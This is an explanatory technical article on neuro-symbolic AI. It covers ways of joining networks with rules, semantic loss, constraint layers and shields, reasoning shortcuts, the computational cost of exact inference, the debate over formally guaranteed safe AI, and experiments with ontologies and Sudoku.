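# Neuro-symbolic AI as a route to trustworthy systems, and how to fund competing technical approaches

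## What neuro-symbolic systems combine and what "trustworthy" means

Neuro-symbolic AI is the branch of AI research that combines neural networks with symbolic components. A neural network is a model whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data. The large language models behind chatbots and most systems that recognise faces or speech are neural networks. A symbolic component applies defined operations to explicit statements, rules, programs or graphs, as a calculator or database engine does. In a neuro-symbolic system, a symbolic component helps train the network, or helps produce or check its output.

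Symbolic methods were an early favourite in AI. Neural networks overtook them in the early 2010s, and papers on combining the two began to multiply around 2021, according to *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a November 2025 news feature in Scientific American. Much of the interest comes from a hope that the combination will be more trustworthy than a neural network alone. This is hard to assess because "combination" and "trustworthy" can each mean several things.

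### What each part does well and badly

Neural networks learn from examples, which lets them handle photographs, speech and ordinary prose, where nobody has managed to write down adequate rules. They also produce made-up information and become unreliable on questions beyond their training data. A person can follow the workings of a symbolic system, and a rule that holds for every number holds for numbers the system has never processed, but someone has to supply the rules. Cyc, a project that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to write common sense down in logic, now holds more than 25 million axioms. One of its rules of thumb, that people love their children, has exceptions. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told Scientific American that turning common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

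Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, list three weaknesses of logic-based AI. Complete knowledge is almost never available in applications, few statements about the world are true without qualification, and logic handles sensor data and statistical patterns poorly. They list six weaknesses for neural networks: weak structured reasoning, the need for large amounts of data, difficulty in absorbing expert knowledge, opacity, outputs that may violate constraints, and worse performance when conditions drift from the training data. Their evidence on structured reasoning comes partly from experiments from 2018 with recurrent networks and from 2022 with early language models, and models have improved a great deal since. The problem with constraints is more persistent, because a network of any size that spreads probability over possible outputs can put some of it on a forbidden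 one.

According to the robotics researcher Jiayuan Mao, a neural network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. When a network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out the relations, a tenth of the examples is enough to reach the same accuracy, and a hundredth gives 92 per cent. The task suits this method because a short list of relations covers the questions.

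The best-known objection to neuro-symbolic AI comes from Richard Sutton, a Turing prize winner, who argued in a 2019 essay that hand-built knowledge has repeatedly lost to systems that put more data and computation into search and learning. Sutton still thinks that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, has called neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. Chess provides evidence for both sides. Programs that learned from large amounts of game data beat programs built on human strategy, yet Stockfish, the best program today, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves. Sutton's argument seems to count more against handwritten rules than against symbolic operations in general, since search is a symbolic operation.

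### Ways of joining them

The loosest arrangement uses rules only during training. Training lowers a loss, a number that measures error, and engineers can add a penalty to the loss whenever the network's output breaks a rule. Logic tensor networks, for example, give each statement a truth value between 0 and 1, so the penalty can shrink gradually as the network comes closer to compliance. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, distinguish sharply between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A penalty only encourages compliance, because training can leave a violation in place if that reduces the rest of the loss enough, and nothing prevents the trained network from breaking a rule on a new input.

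Other systems have the network write a query, a program or a plan, which a symbolic component then runs. In the Program-Aided Language model, a language model turns a word problem into Python code, the code computes the answer, and the language model puts the answer back into words. This makes the arithmetic exact, but the system can still make mistakes in formalisation, the translation of natural language or perception into statements that a symbolic component can process. When Lenat and Gary Marcus asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's logical language, the result looked expert at first glance but made the date the thing that was touching the object.

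A checker accepts or rejects what the network proposes. For example, AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's mathematics system, writes proofs for a proof checker called Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so bad guesses use up computing time but are never accepted as theorems.

A filter acts while the system is in use. It can assign zero probability to any next word that would break a required format. A shield similarly blocks or replaces actions that would break a safety specification, which is a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. The protection depends on assumptions about perception and the environment, as Marra and colleagues point out. For example, a shield on a driving system cannot protect a pedestrian whom the cameras miss.

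In the remaining arrangement, the symbolic part runs the search and calls a neural network as a subroutine. This part may be a solver, which is a program that finds answers satisfying a set of formal constraints or shows that none exist, or it may be another search procedure. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searched a tree of moves and used networks to choose the promising branches, because the full tree has about 10^170 positions, too many to search.

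Most of these are hybrid systems, in which the two parts stay separate. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez (2025) also describes a tighter integration that works as a cycle. One algorithm translates rules into a network, training revises the network, and another algorithm extracts rules from the result for people to inspect and reason with. Extraction is the bottleneck, and d'Avila Garcez considers it daunting and perhaps impossible for networks the size of a large language model.

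Henry Kautz, a computer scientist, proposed six categories in 2022 whose notation shows which part feeds or contains the other:

- Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic has symbols going in and coming out with a network between, as in machine translation.
- Symbolic[Neuro] is a symbolic program that calls a network.
- Neuro∣Symbolic is a cascade from network to symbolic stage.
- Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro compiles rules into training.
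- Neuro_{Symbolic} holds a network's predictions to a fixed schema.
- Neuro[Symbolic] builds symbolic reasoning steps into a network.

In *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, Mättas, Järv and Tammet match these categories to a longer list of couplings, which also includes two-way repair loops and workflows for human audit.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, August 2026) describes systems on four sliding scales rather than in separate categories. Reasoning runs from implicit pattern completion to formal inference. Assurances run from none to properties that the design guarantees. Interfacing runs from internal numbers that nobody can read to symbols with unambiguous meaning. Learning covers how far a system relies on data, supplied knowledge, or both. AlphaProof rates high on assurance and low on explaining why it tried a particular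 lemma. The table combines the mapping by Mättas and colleagues with the kind of assurance that Chiatti and colleagues describe.

| Way of joining | Kautz's categories | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Rules shape training | Neuro:Symbolic→Neuro; Neuro_{Symbolic} | Violations become less likely |
| Network writes a query, program or plan | Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic; Neuro∣Symbolic | Running and testing the program catches some errors |
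| Checker accepts or rejects | Neuro∣Symbolic; Neuro[Symbolic]; sometimes Symbolic-Neuro-Symbolic | Each accepted output has the checked property |
| Filter limits outputs in use | Neuro∣Symbolic; Neuro[Symbolic] | Forbidden outputs get zero probability |
| Solver or search calls a network | Symbolic[Neuro] | The search never leaves the rules |

Neuro∣Symbolic appears in three of the five rows, with assurances of quite different strength. Kautz's categories describe how the neural and symbolic parts are connected, but a buyer or funder who cares about reliability needs the assurances in the right-hand column. The RAIL scales come closer to describing these, though Chiatti and colleagues acknowledge that their treatment is qualitative and still lacks concrete metrics.

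### A worked example: adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced a small task that researchers in the field still use. The system receives two images of handwritten digits and must give their sum. The training examples are labeled with the sum but not with the individual digits. A neural network identifies the digit in each image, and a one-line rule adds the two digits.

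Suppose the network reads image 1 as a 3 with probability 0.7 or an 8 with probability 0.3, and image 2 as a 5 with probability 0.6 or a 6 with probability 0.4. If the two readings are independent, the probability of a sum is the total, over all digit pairs that add up to it, of the two reading probabilities multiplied together:

- sum 8 (3 + 5): 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42
- sum 9 (3 + 6): 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
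- sum 13 (8 + 5): 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18
- sum 14 (8 + 6): 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12

The label gives the correct sum as 8. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to this answer, −ln 0.42, or about 0.87. To lower the loss, training must raise 0.42, which comes entirely from the pair 3 and 5. The network turns raw scores for the ten digits into probabilities, and calculus shows that each score should change in proportion to the probability the digit has once the sum is known, minus the probability the network gave it. For image 1, the score for 3 rises in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and the score for 8 falls by the same amount. For image 2, the score for 5 rises in proportion to 0.4, and the score for 6 falls by the same amount. If the label had been 13, training would have raised the score for 8 on image 1 and lowered the score for 3. The addition rule stays fixed during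 training, but the error passes back through it to the network that reads the digits.

A single label can be ambiguous, since 4 + 4 also makes 8, but training on many pairs resolves the ambiguity. Only 0 + 0 makes 0, so the network learns from those pairs what a zero looks like. When a zero is paired with any other image, the sum is then a label for that image. Weaker supervision can leave the ambiguity unresolved. If the training signal is only that the digits in two images must add up to the digit in a third, a network that reads every image as 0 satisfies the rule. This is the simplest case of a reasoning shortcut, in which a network learns the wrong meanings for symbols but still produces correct final answers.

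Manhaeve and colleagues compared their system with a network that took both images at once and chose among the 19 possible sums. Their system, which included the addition rule, learned faster and ended more accurate. A better-designed network, which applied the same image-processing layers to each digit separately, narrowed the gap but did not close it. With a small change to the rule, the system trained on single digits could also add three-digit numbers. The first network could not, because it could output only the 19 original sums. The system was somewhat less accurate on the longer numbers, because each extra digit is another chance of a misreading. If a system reads each digit correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it reads all six digits correctly only about 89 per cent of the time.

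Longer numbers also require more computation. Two four-digit numbers have 10^8 possible joint readings, too many to list for every training example. *DeepProofLog* (2025) keeps the same task and also trains by maximising the probability of the true sum. It works column by column with a probability for the carry, so each column involves only 100 digit pairs. Addition can be split up this way, but nobody knows an efficient method for exact calculations of this kind in general.

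### Six properties behind one word

Mättas and colleagues divide the field's aims into performance, understandability, reliability and ethics, and give a testable question for each. A finer division is useful here because the digit adder can do perfectly on one property and badly on a closely related one.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is separate from obeying constraints. The adder always outputs the sum of the two digits it reads, so it respects arithmetic on every input, but its answer is still wrong when it misreads an 8 as a 3. A guarantee, meaning a proved statement that a specification holds under stated assumptions, can therefore be sound without lowering the error rate.

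A system is robust to distribution shift if it still works when the data it is used on differs from the data it learned from. The adder can handle longer numbers because the rule covers them, but the rule doesn't help if a new scanner blurs the images. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of shift.

A system's confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 42 per cent of the answers to which it gives probability 0.42 are right. Multiplying the probabilities of two digit readings, 0.7 and 0.6, gives a calibrated result only if both readings are calibrated and their errors are independent. If one person wrote both digits, the errors may not be independent, because untidy handwriting could cause errors in both readings.

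Inspectable reasoning is easier to show. The adder leaves a trace, 3 + 5 = 8, so a person can correct the 3 and rerun the sum. Marra and colleagues note that such a trace faithfully explains the symbolic computation but does not explain how the network arrived at the 3.

Accountability depends on the people and procedures around a system as much as on its design. Mättas and colleagues count evidence of accountability only where there is both an explicit record, such as an audit log or a policy, and a workflow that uses it. Belle and Marcus, strong advocates of neuro-symbolic AI, say it is no magic solution for trustworthiness, partly because formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

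### What counts as neuro-symbolic

Researchers disagree about whether a language model that calls Python or Lean counts as neuro-symbolic. Marcus takes the broadest view in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He includes AlphaProof, OpenAI's Code Interpreter and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, the last because its control program contains a large if-then conditional with 486 branch points. Kautz's University of Virginia page, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, describes the subject as giving language models the ability to use formal reasoning tools. D'Avila Garcez says that having words as input and output does not make a language model neuro-symbolic, but that an agent that generates code and has it executed is neuro-symbolic.

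Mättas and colleagues are stricter. They treat retrieval and tool calls as adjacent context unless the network produces a formal object, such as a query or a proof, that a defined operation then runs or checks. Their test includes a Lean proof but excludes a web search. A Python script also appears to qualify, but Belle and Marcus leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a solver for logical formulas. Unlike a proof checker, which rejects a wrong proof, an interpreter runs a wrong program as written.

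For judging evidence, the label matters less than whether the network can bypass the symbolic part. A network with optional tools can do so. In the usual design, which slides from UNC Charlotte describe step by step, the language model determines whether to answer directly or call a tool. The symbolic part is binding if every output must pass through it. The digit adder's symbolic part is binding because the system can produce a sum only through the addition rule. Rules that shape only training do not bind the output.

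The meaning of any comparison depends on which of these systems are being compared. Researchers compare a neuro-symbolic system with a neural baseline, which has no binding symbolic component. A gain over a network alone may show only that tools such as calculators are useful, while a gain over a network that can already choose to call the same tools is some evidence about the value of making them compulsory. The evidence also depends on how broadly neuro-symbolic AI is defined. On Marcus's definition, the success of commercial coding agents is evidence for neuro-symbolic AI, but on a stricter one much of it is evidence for the baseline. Chiatti and colleagues observe that companies already surround their networks with symbolic control code and ship working products without formal neuro-symbolic methods, which makes it harder to say what additional research money would buy.

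A research funder has to divide a limited budget among these ways of combining neural and symbolic parts, and between them and work on neural networks alone, before anyone knows which approach will deliver which of the six properties. Neural networks alone also keep improving, so an advantage that justifies a grant today may be gone before the project ends.

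## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

Of the six properties, obeying constraints is the best suited to mathematical proof, because an engineer can often state a constraint exactly and prove that a system will meet it. But every such proof rests on assumptions, and many of them are about cameras, roads and people and cannot be proved.

### Encouraging a rule and enforcing it

Suppose a network takes a photograph of a traffic light and outputs a separate probability that each lamp is on: 0.8 for red, 0.3 for amber and 0.1 for green. An engineer wants its output to satisfy the rule that exactly one lamp is on. If the three probabilities are independent, red alone has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504. Amber alone has 0.054 and green alone 0.014, so the allowed combinations total 0.572. The other 0.428 is on forbidden combinations, about half of it on red and amber together.

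Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turn that total into a penalty for use in training:

semantic loss = −log Σ_{allowed y} Π_i p_i^{y_i} (1 − p_i)^{1 − y_i}

Here y is a combination of outputs, y_i is 1 if output i is true and 0 if it is false, and p_i is the network's probability that output i is true. The sum is the 0.572 above, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.572, or about 0.56. It would be zero if all the probability lay on allowed combinations. Engineers multiply it by a chosen weight and add it to the ordinary loss. Xu and colleagues prove that only this function and its multiples satisfy a short list of axioms. It therefore gives the same penalty for any two equivalent ways of writing a rule, unlike penalties based on fuzzy logic. It also needs no labels, so a network can use it to learn from unlabelled photographs.

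Like any penalty, semantic loss only encourages compliance. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that even a network with zero semantic loss on every training example may break the rule on a new photograph.

A constraint layer keeps the rule in place while the system is in use. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace the last layer of a network with this distribution:

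P(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_y q(y | x) · c(x, y)

The network supplies q, its probability for output y given input x. The factor c is 1 if the rule allows y and 0 if it doesn't, and dividing by Z makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. For the traffic light, Z is again 0.572. Red alone rises to 0.504 / 0.572 = 0.88, amber alone gets 0.09 and green alone 0.02, while the combination of red and amber falls from 0.216 to zero. A forbidden output always gets zero probability because its q is multiplied by zero. This holds for every input, however badly the network has learned, provided that q gives some probability to at least one allowed output. The semantic loss doesn't guarantee this, and in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, a quarter or more of the outputs it produced still broke the rules.

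A constraint layer enforces its rule even when the rule is wrong. British traffic lights show red and amber together just before green, so the engineer's rule, which forbids this combination, fails there. The layer then gives zero probability to the right answer on every photograph of that signal, and training cannot change this. A network trained with a penalty for breaking the rule could still learn the exception from labelled examples. Softer methods therefore have an advantage when the people writing the rules are unsure of them.

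### How a shield works

Unlike a rule about a single photograph, a rule about actions usually requires looking ahead, because an action that is harmless now can make an accident unavoidable a few seconds later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) deal with this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* by computing a shield before the learning system takes its first action.

The method needs a safety specification and a model of the environment. The specification is a formula in temporal logic, a language with operators such as "always", "next" and "until". It has to rule out a specific bad event, such as the water in a tank falling below one litre or a valve closing within three seconds of opening. The model can be coarse, with a finite number of states, but it must be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment could do.

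An algorithm then combines the two into a game. In each round, an opponent representing the environment makes a move and the system picks an action. The system loses if it enters an unsafe state. The algorithm removes the unsafe states, then removes every state from which the opponent can force the system into a removed one, and repeats this until there are no more to remove. From each remaining state, the system has a way to stay safe forever. The shield allows only actions that lead to those states. It can give the system a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the system choose and intervene only when the choice is unsafe.

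Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. In a simplified version, the car moves along a row of cells. Its speed is the number of cells it covers per step, and before each move it can raise, hold or lower its speed by one. Braking from speed 3 takes 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells. At speed 3 with two free cells ahead, the car is still on solid ground but can no longer stop in time, so the algorithm that computes the shield excludes that state from the safe ones. With six free cells, the shield lets the car hold speed 3, because three cells will remain after the move. With five, holding speed would leave only two, so the shield makes the car brake.

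The guarantee holds from the start of training and for any learning method, because the proof doesn't depend on the network. It does, however, assume that the brakes work. If ice makes them fail for one step, a car at speed 3 with three free cells goes over the edge, even though the proof is correct. The engineer can fix the model by letting the opponent cause one brake failure. Speed 3 then requires six free cells instead of three, so the car has to drive more slowly near the edge even on dry days.

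Errors in perception can also break the guarantee. If the camera reports six free cells when there are only four, the shield lets the car hold speed 3, which leaves one free cell when the car needs three. An engineer who knows that the camera is never wrong by more than two cells can subtract two from every reading and keep the guarantee. Such a bound is much harder to find for a network that occasionally misses a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues conclude that allowing for uncertainty may mean accepting probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can require much more computation.

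### Right answers from wrong symbols

Constraint layers and shields work on symbols such as "red light", and their guarantees are useful only if the symbols mean what their names suggest. If people label the symbols in the training data, whether they do is an ordinary question of accuracy. If people label only the final answers, as with the digit adder, the network may take a reasoning shortcut.

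The simplest full example uses XOR, the logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The system receives two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the training labels give only the XOR of the pair. Suppose the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| True digits | Network's reading | Correct XOR | System's XOR | Correct AND | System's AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
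| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system answers all four XOR cases correctly even though it gets every symbol wrong. More data cannot help, because there are no other cases. If someone reuses the same network for AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1, the system fails on two of the four cases.

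Marconato and colleagues show how to count such shortcuts. If the network reads both images at once, there are 4^4 = 256 ways to map true pairs onto perceived pairs, and 16 of them, the intended reading and 15 shortcuts, get every XOR answer right. If the network applies the same reader to each image separately, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Replacing XOR with addition rules out that shortcut too, because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

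The problem arises when a rule gives the same answer for different combinations of symbols. With such a rule, a sufficiently flexible network can get every answer right, even on unlimited data, while getting the symbols completely wrong. Changing the architecture does little to help, because all the standard ways of applying the same rule allow these shortcuts unless they also restrict what the network can learn.

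Suppose a driving system must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights stops every time it should, but its explanation is false. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance, which may cross a red light in an emergency, the ambulance would drive on with pedestrians in the road. A formal check of the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" would still succeed, because the network never reports a pedestrian and so the rule never applies. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats satisfying a rule in this way as a separate kind of shortcut, alongside misreading symbols.

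Shortcuts are harmless if the system keeps to its original task and rules and nobody relies on its explanations. They appear regularly in the field's benchmarks, but it is hard to estimate how often they occur in real applications. They are most dangerous when people want to reuse parts of a system, explain its decisions or verify its behaviour, which are the uses where neuro-symbolic methods are most promising.

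The most direct remedy is to label the symbols as well as the answers. This takes annotators time, and in the worst case they must cover every combination of symbols, about a million for 20 yes-or-no symbols. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduce this work by labelling a handful of examples and training the network to take account of how similar each new input is to them. They report significant improvements on a real driving dataset as well as on synthetic tasks. But the method relies on the network representing examples of the same symbol similarly, and according to Marconato and colleagues, neither this method nor full labelling has removed every shortcut from the driving task.

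Training on several tasks at once can also rule out a wrong reading. Training on XOR and AND together rules out the swap, since the swap gets two AND answers wrong. But each extra task needs its own labels, and a poorly chosen task can leave wrong readings in place. Marconato and colleagues give a small example in which the network must report both the sum of two digits and whether the first is larger, and a wrong reading of the digits still fits all the training data. Methods that need no labels tend to miss some wrong readings. One of them trains the network to redraw each image from the symbols it has read, which catches a network that reads two different digits as the same one. It cannot catch the swap, because a 0 that is always read as 1 is just as easy to redraw.

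In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) provide an algorithm that correctly determines, before training, whether a set of explicit rules allows shortcuts, and another that adds rules until only the intended reading fits. They also prove that the first problem is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. Every known method can therefore take exponential time in the worst case, although the algorithms worked on their eight benchmark domains.

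### Doubt and the independence assumption

People can also correct the symbols while the system is in use. A person who sees that the network has read a pedestrian as a red light can fix the reading, and engineers can train the network on the correction. This requires symbols that people understand. It also takes their time, so it helps a great deal if the system flags the symbols most likely to be wrong.

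Many neuro-symbolic systems represent ambiguity poorly because, for speed, they assume that the symbols are independent once the image is given. The XOR labels leave two readings of the symbols open. For an image of a 1 followed by a 0, a network that reflected this ambiguity would give probability 0.5 to each of the pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1). A system that assumes independence multiplies a separate probability for each symbol. Each symbol then has probability 0.5 of being a 1, so all four pairs get 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), which lead to the wrong XOR answer. The probability of the right answer drops from 1 to 0.5. Training can bring it back to 1 only by making the network certain of one reading, which may be the wrong one.

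Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) is devoted to the question, and Marconato and colleagues cite a later proof that, for most rules, the assumption prevents a system from representing its own uncertainty about shortcuts. Marra and colleagues reply that independence is a modelling choice and that the proof applies only to systems that assume it. Several neuro-symbolic methods let symbols depend on one another directly, and DeepProbLog, the language behind the digit adder, can express dependence through shared causes. Both sides seem to be right, because the languages can express dependence, but many working systems assume independence because it reduces computing time.

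One approach is to train several networks and encourage them to learn different readings. Averaging one network that reads the digits correctly with one that swaps them gives exactly the desired split between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Marconato and colleagues report that 5 to 10 networks are enough in practice, and that asking people to label the symbols on which the networks disagree reduces the number of labels needed.

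### What exact calculation costs

The total Z(x) in the constraint layer is a sum over all allowed outputs. With 100 yes-or-no outputs there are more than 10^30 combinations, so listing them is impractical. Some rules have enough structure to make listing unnecessary. For the rule that exactly one lamp is on, an algorithm can go through the lamps in turn and track two probabilities, that none has been on so far and that exactly one has. After red these are 0.2 and 0.8, after amber 0.14 and 0.62, and after green 0.126 and 0.572. The last number is Z(x), and each further lamp would add only one more step.

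There is strong reason to think that no method can calculate Z exactly and efficiently for every rule. Suppose the network gives every output a probability of one half. Each of the 2^n combinations then has the same probability, and Z is the number of allowed combinations divided by 2^n. A method that calculates Z exactly for every rule could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula. This makes the problem #P-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for a whole class of counting problems. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist, which is NP-complete.

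Compilation looks for the useful structure automatically. A program translates the rule into a circuit, a fixed arrangement of additions and multiplications like the running totals above. Engineers compile the rule once and can then reuse the circuit for every input. Each exact calculation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, so compilation works very well when the circuit is small. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the size of the rule. Ahmed and colleagues report a circuit of size 10^10 for paths across a 12 × 12 map. Some rules do not compile in a reasonable time.

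Training often does not need exact answers. Seibt, De Raedt and Marra (2026), in *EM-NeSy*, show that the network needs only the probability of each symbol given the label, the same quantity that drove the updates in the digit example. Any solver can compute this probability, including one that works by sampling. An approximation may slow or bias learning, and it is not enough on its own to support a guarantee.

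Certified bounds can show that a network meets a probabilistic specification without a solver having to check every possible combination. Suppose the specification allows at most a 1 per cent probability of a forbidden output. The combinations checked so far account for 99.5 per cent of the probability, with 99.3 points allowed and 0.2 forbidden. The remaining 0.5 points could be allowed or forbidden, so the probability of a violation lies between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent. This is below the limit, so the solver can stop. Marra and colleagues describe methods that narrow such bounds for as long as time allows. The bounds are guaranteed only for the probabilities the network assigns, and if it is badly calibrated, the true rate of violations may lie outside them.

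### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposes building safety cases for powerful AI systems around proofs of this kind. The British research agency ARIA has since funded a similar programme. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of a particular harm. A shield is a small working example, with the coarse model of the road as its world model. The approach is attractive because a proof covers every situation that the model includes, while tests cover only a sample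 of situations.

Critics object that nobody can write a complete model or specification of the real world. Andrew Dickson argued in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and can cover at best a rough approximation of what a system will do in the physical world. The specification is as much of a problem as the model. A formula for "do not injure anyone" has to permit a surgeon's incision and forbid the same cut elsewhere, and a system can satisfy the formula while doing something its designers never wanted.

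Learning the world model from data only shifts the difficulty to the learned components. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that an output inherits the limits of every fitted component that helped produce it, and that these components' errors grow outside the training data. Checking the components directly is also hard. Chiatti and colleagues observe that verifying neural networks often depends on simplified assumptions or a lot of computation.

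Supporters of the proposal answer that a world model must be conservative, like the model of the road that allowed for a brake failure, but need not be complete or exact. An approximate model with a known margin of error can still support a proof. Supporters also expect AI systems to do much of the modeling and proof writing, while people review the specifications and a small, trusted program checks the proofs. While the system runs, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when they diverge. Where full certification is out of reach, Marra and colleagues suggest more modest targets, such as certifying single components or giving guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions.

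These replies are convincing where physics is well understood and engineers agree on what counts as failure, as with a robot arm behind a fence. They are weaker in open settings, because a conservative model has to allow for everything its designers cannot rule out. In the cliff example, allowing for one brake failure doubled the distance the car needed at speed 3. If the model allows for any number of failures, the car is safe only when parked. An AI assistant that talks to millions of people is much closer to that extreme, because there is no agreed formula for the harm it might do and no model of its users with a known margin of error.

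## Experiments on neural networks with logical constraints

Even when a proof establishes that a system will never break a rule, experiments are needed to measure how often the network would break it without enforcement, and whether enforcement makes the answers more accurate. The most informative experiments train the same network on the same data, with and without the rules.

### Consistency and accuracy

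In *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026) ran an experiment on neural networks with logical constraints from an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations they can have. In their running example, artists can influence other artists and sign to record labels, but a label cannot influence an artist. A program that extracts facts from biographies should therefore never conclude that Dischord Records influenced The Smiths, even when a sentence is confusing.

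The experiment used an artificial ontology with ten kinds of thing and five relations, compiled into a circuit that generated four datasets of varying difficulty. Each system had to identify the kinds of two things and every relation between them. It was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on 500 new ones. Results are averages over three runs. The neural baseline was a small network with two hidden layers. The alternatives were the same kind of network with semantic loss (a training penalty for breaking the rules), one with a constraint layer, and DeepProbLog. The ranges below run from the worst dataset to the best.

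| Method | Outputs consistent with the ontology | Outputs exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.7–30.7% | 6.1–30.6% |
| Semantic loss, three penalty weights | 97.8–100% | 6.1–31.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 99.8–100% | 2.1–5.1% |
| Constraint layer | 100% | 21.9–50.0% |

The network alone was consistent on at most about one example in three. Its lowest figures need some caution, because on two datasets its exact-match rate is higher than its consistency rate. The ontology generated the labels, so an exactly right output should also be consistent, and the two measures evidently don't count quite the same thing.

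DeepProbLog's results show that consistency by itself is worth little. A system that gave the same permitted answer to every question would be perfectly consistent too. Semantic loss also made nearly all outputs consistent, but most of them were still wrong.

Lazzari and colleagues conclude that a stronger penalty raises consistency but reduces exact matches, though the trade-off they measured is small. On one dataset, a penalty a hundred times heavier raised consistency from 97.9 to 98.5 per cent and lowered exact matches from 31.1 to 30.6 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. Exact matches fell most clearly on another dataset, from 16.4 per cent with no penalty to 14.8 per cent with the heaviest one, while consistency rose from 13 per cent to almost 100.

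The constraint layer involved no such trade-off, since it had the most exact matches on all four datasets. Some of this gain may not come from the rules, because the layer can represent dependence between labels, whereas the baseline predicts each label independently. Lazzari and colleagues did not test a network with the same flexibility but no ontology, which would have separated the two effects.

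The benefit also depends on how much the network has to predict. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the types of the two entities, so the network predicted only the relations. The baseline was consistent on 69 to 89 per cent of examples, and semantic loss made no clear difference. The constraint layer was still always consistent, and it had more exact matches than the baseline on three datasets and about the same number on the fourth.

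In both experiments the rules were correct for every example, because the rules and the data came from the same ontology. A handwritten ontology that missed some exceptions would be a harder test.

### Sudoku under distribution shift

In *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue more broadly that neural networks keep breaking rules under distribution shift. They conclude that a symbolic component should check or produce every answer where rules are explicit, checking is easy and violations have serious consequences. Their main test case is Sudoku. If a puzzle has only one solution, any other completed board breaks a rule or changes a clue, so accuracy and compliance are the same. Kong and colleagues say that a purely neural system would refute their thesis if it violated constraints less than 1 per cent of the time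 on a preregistered test with a distribution shift.

Their main figures come from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduced a network called AKOrN and compared it with other learned solvers. The solvers trained on boards with 31 to 42 clues. The table gives the percentage of boards each solver completed, first in that range and then with fewer clues.

| Solver | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues |
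|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Plain transformer | 98.6 | 5.2 |
| Recurrent Relational Network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| Recurrent Transformer | 100 | 30.3 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100 | 89.5 |

These results support the claim that a network can score highly on familiar puzzles without learning the rules. But SATNet is an odd lead example, because it contains a relaxed logical solver, and Kong and colleagues themselves list it elsewhere as a soft form of neuro-symbolic integration. Its collapse is evidence against building rules in loosely, as well as against leaving them out. The training set was also small, at 9,000 easy boards according to *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (2026).

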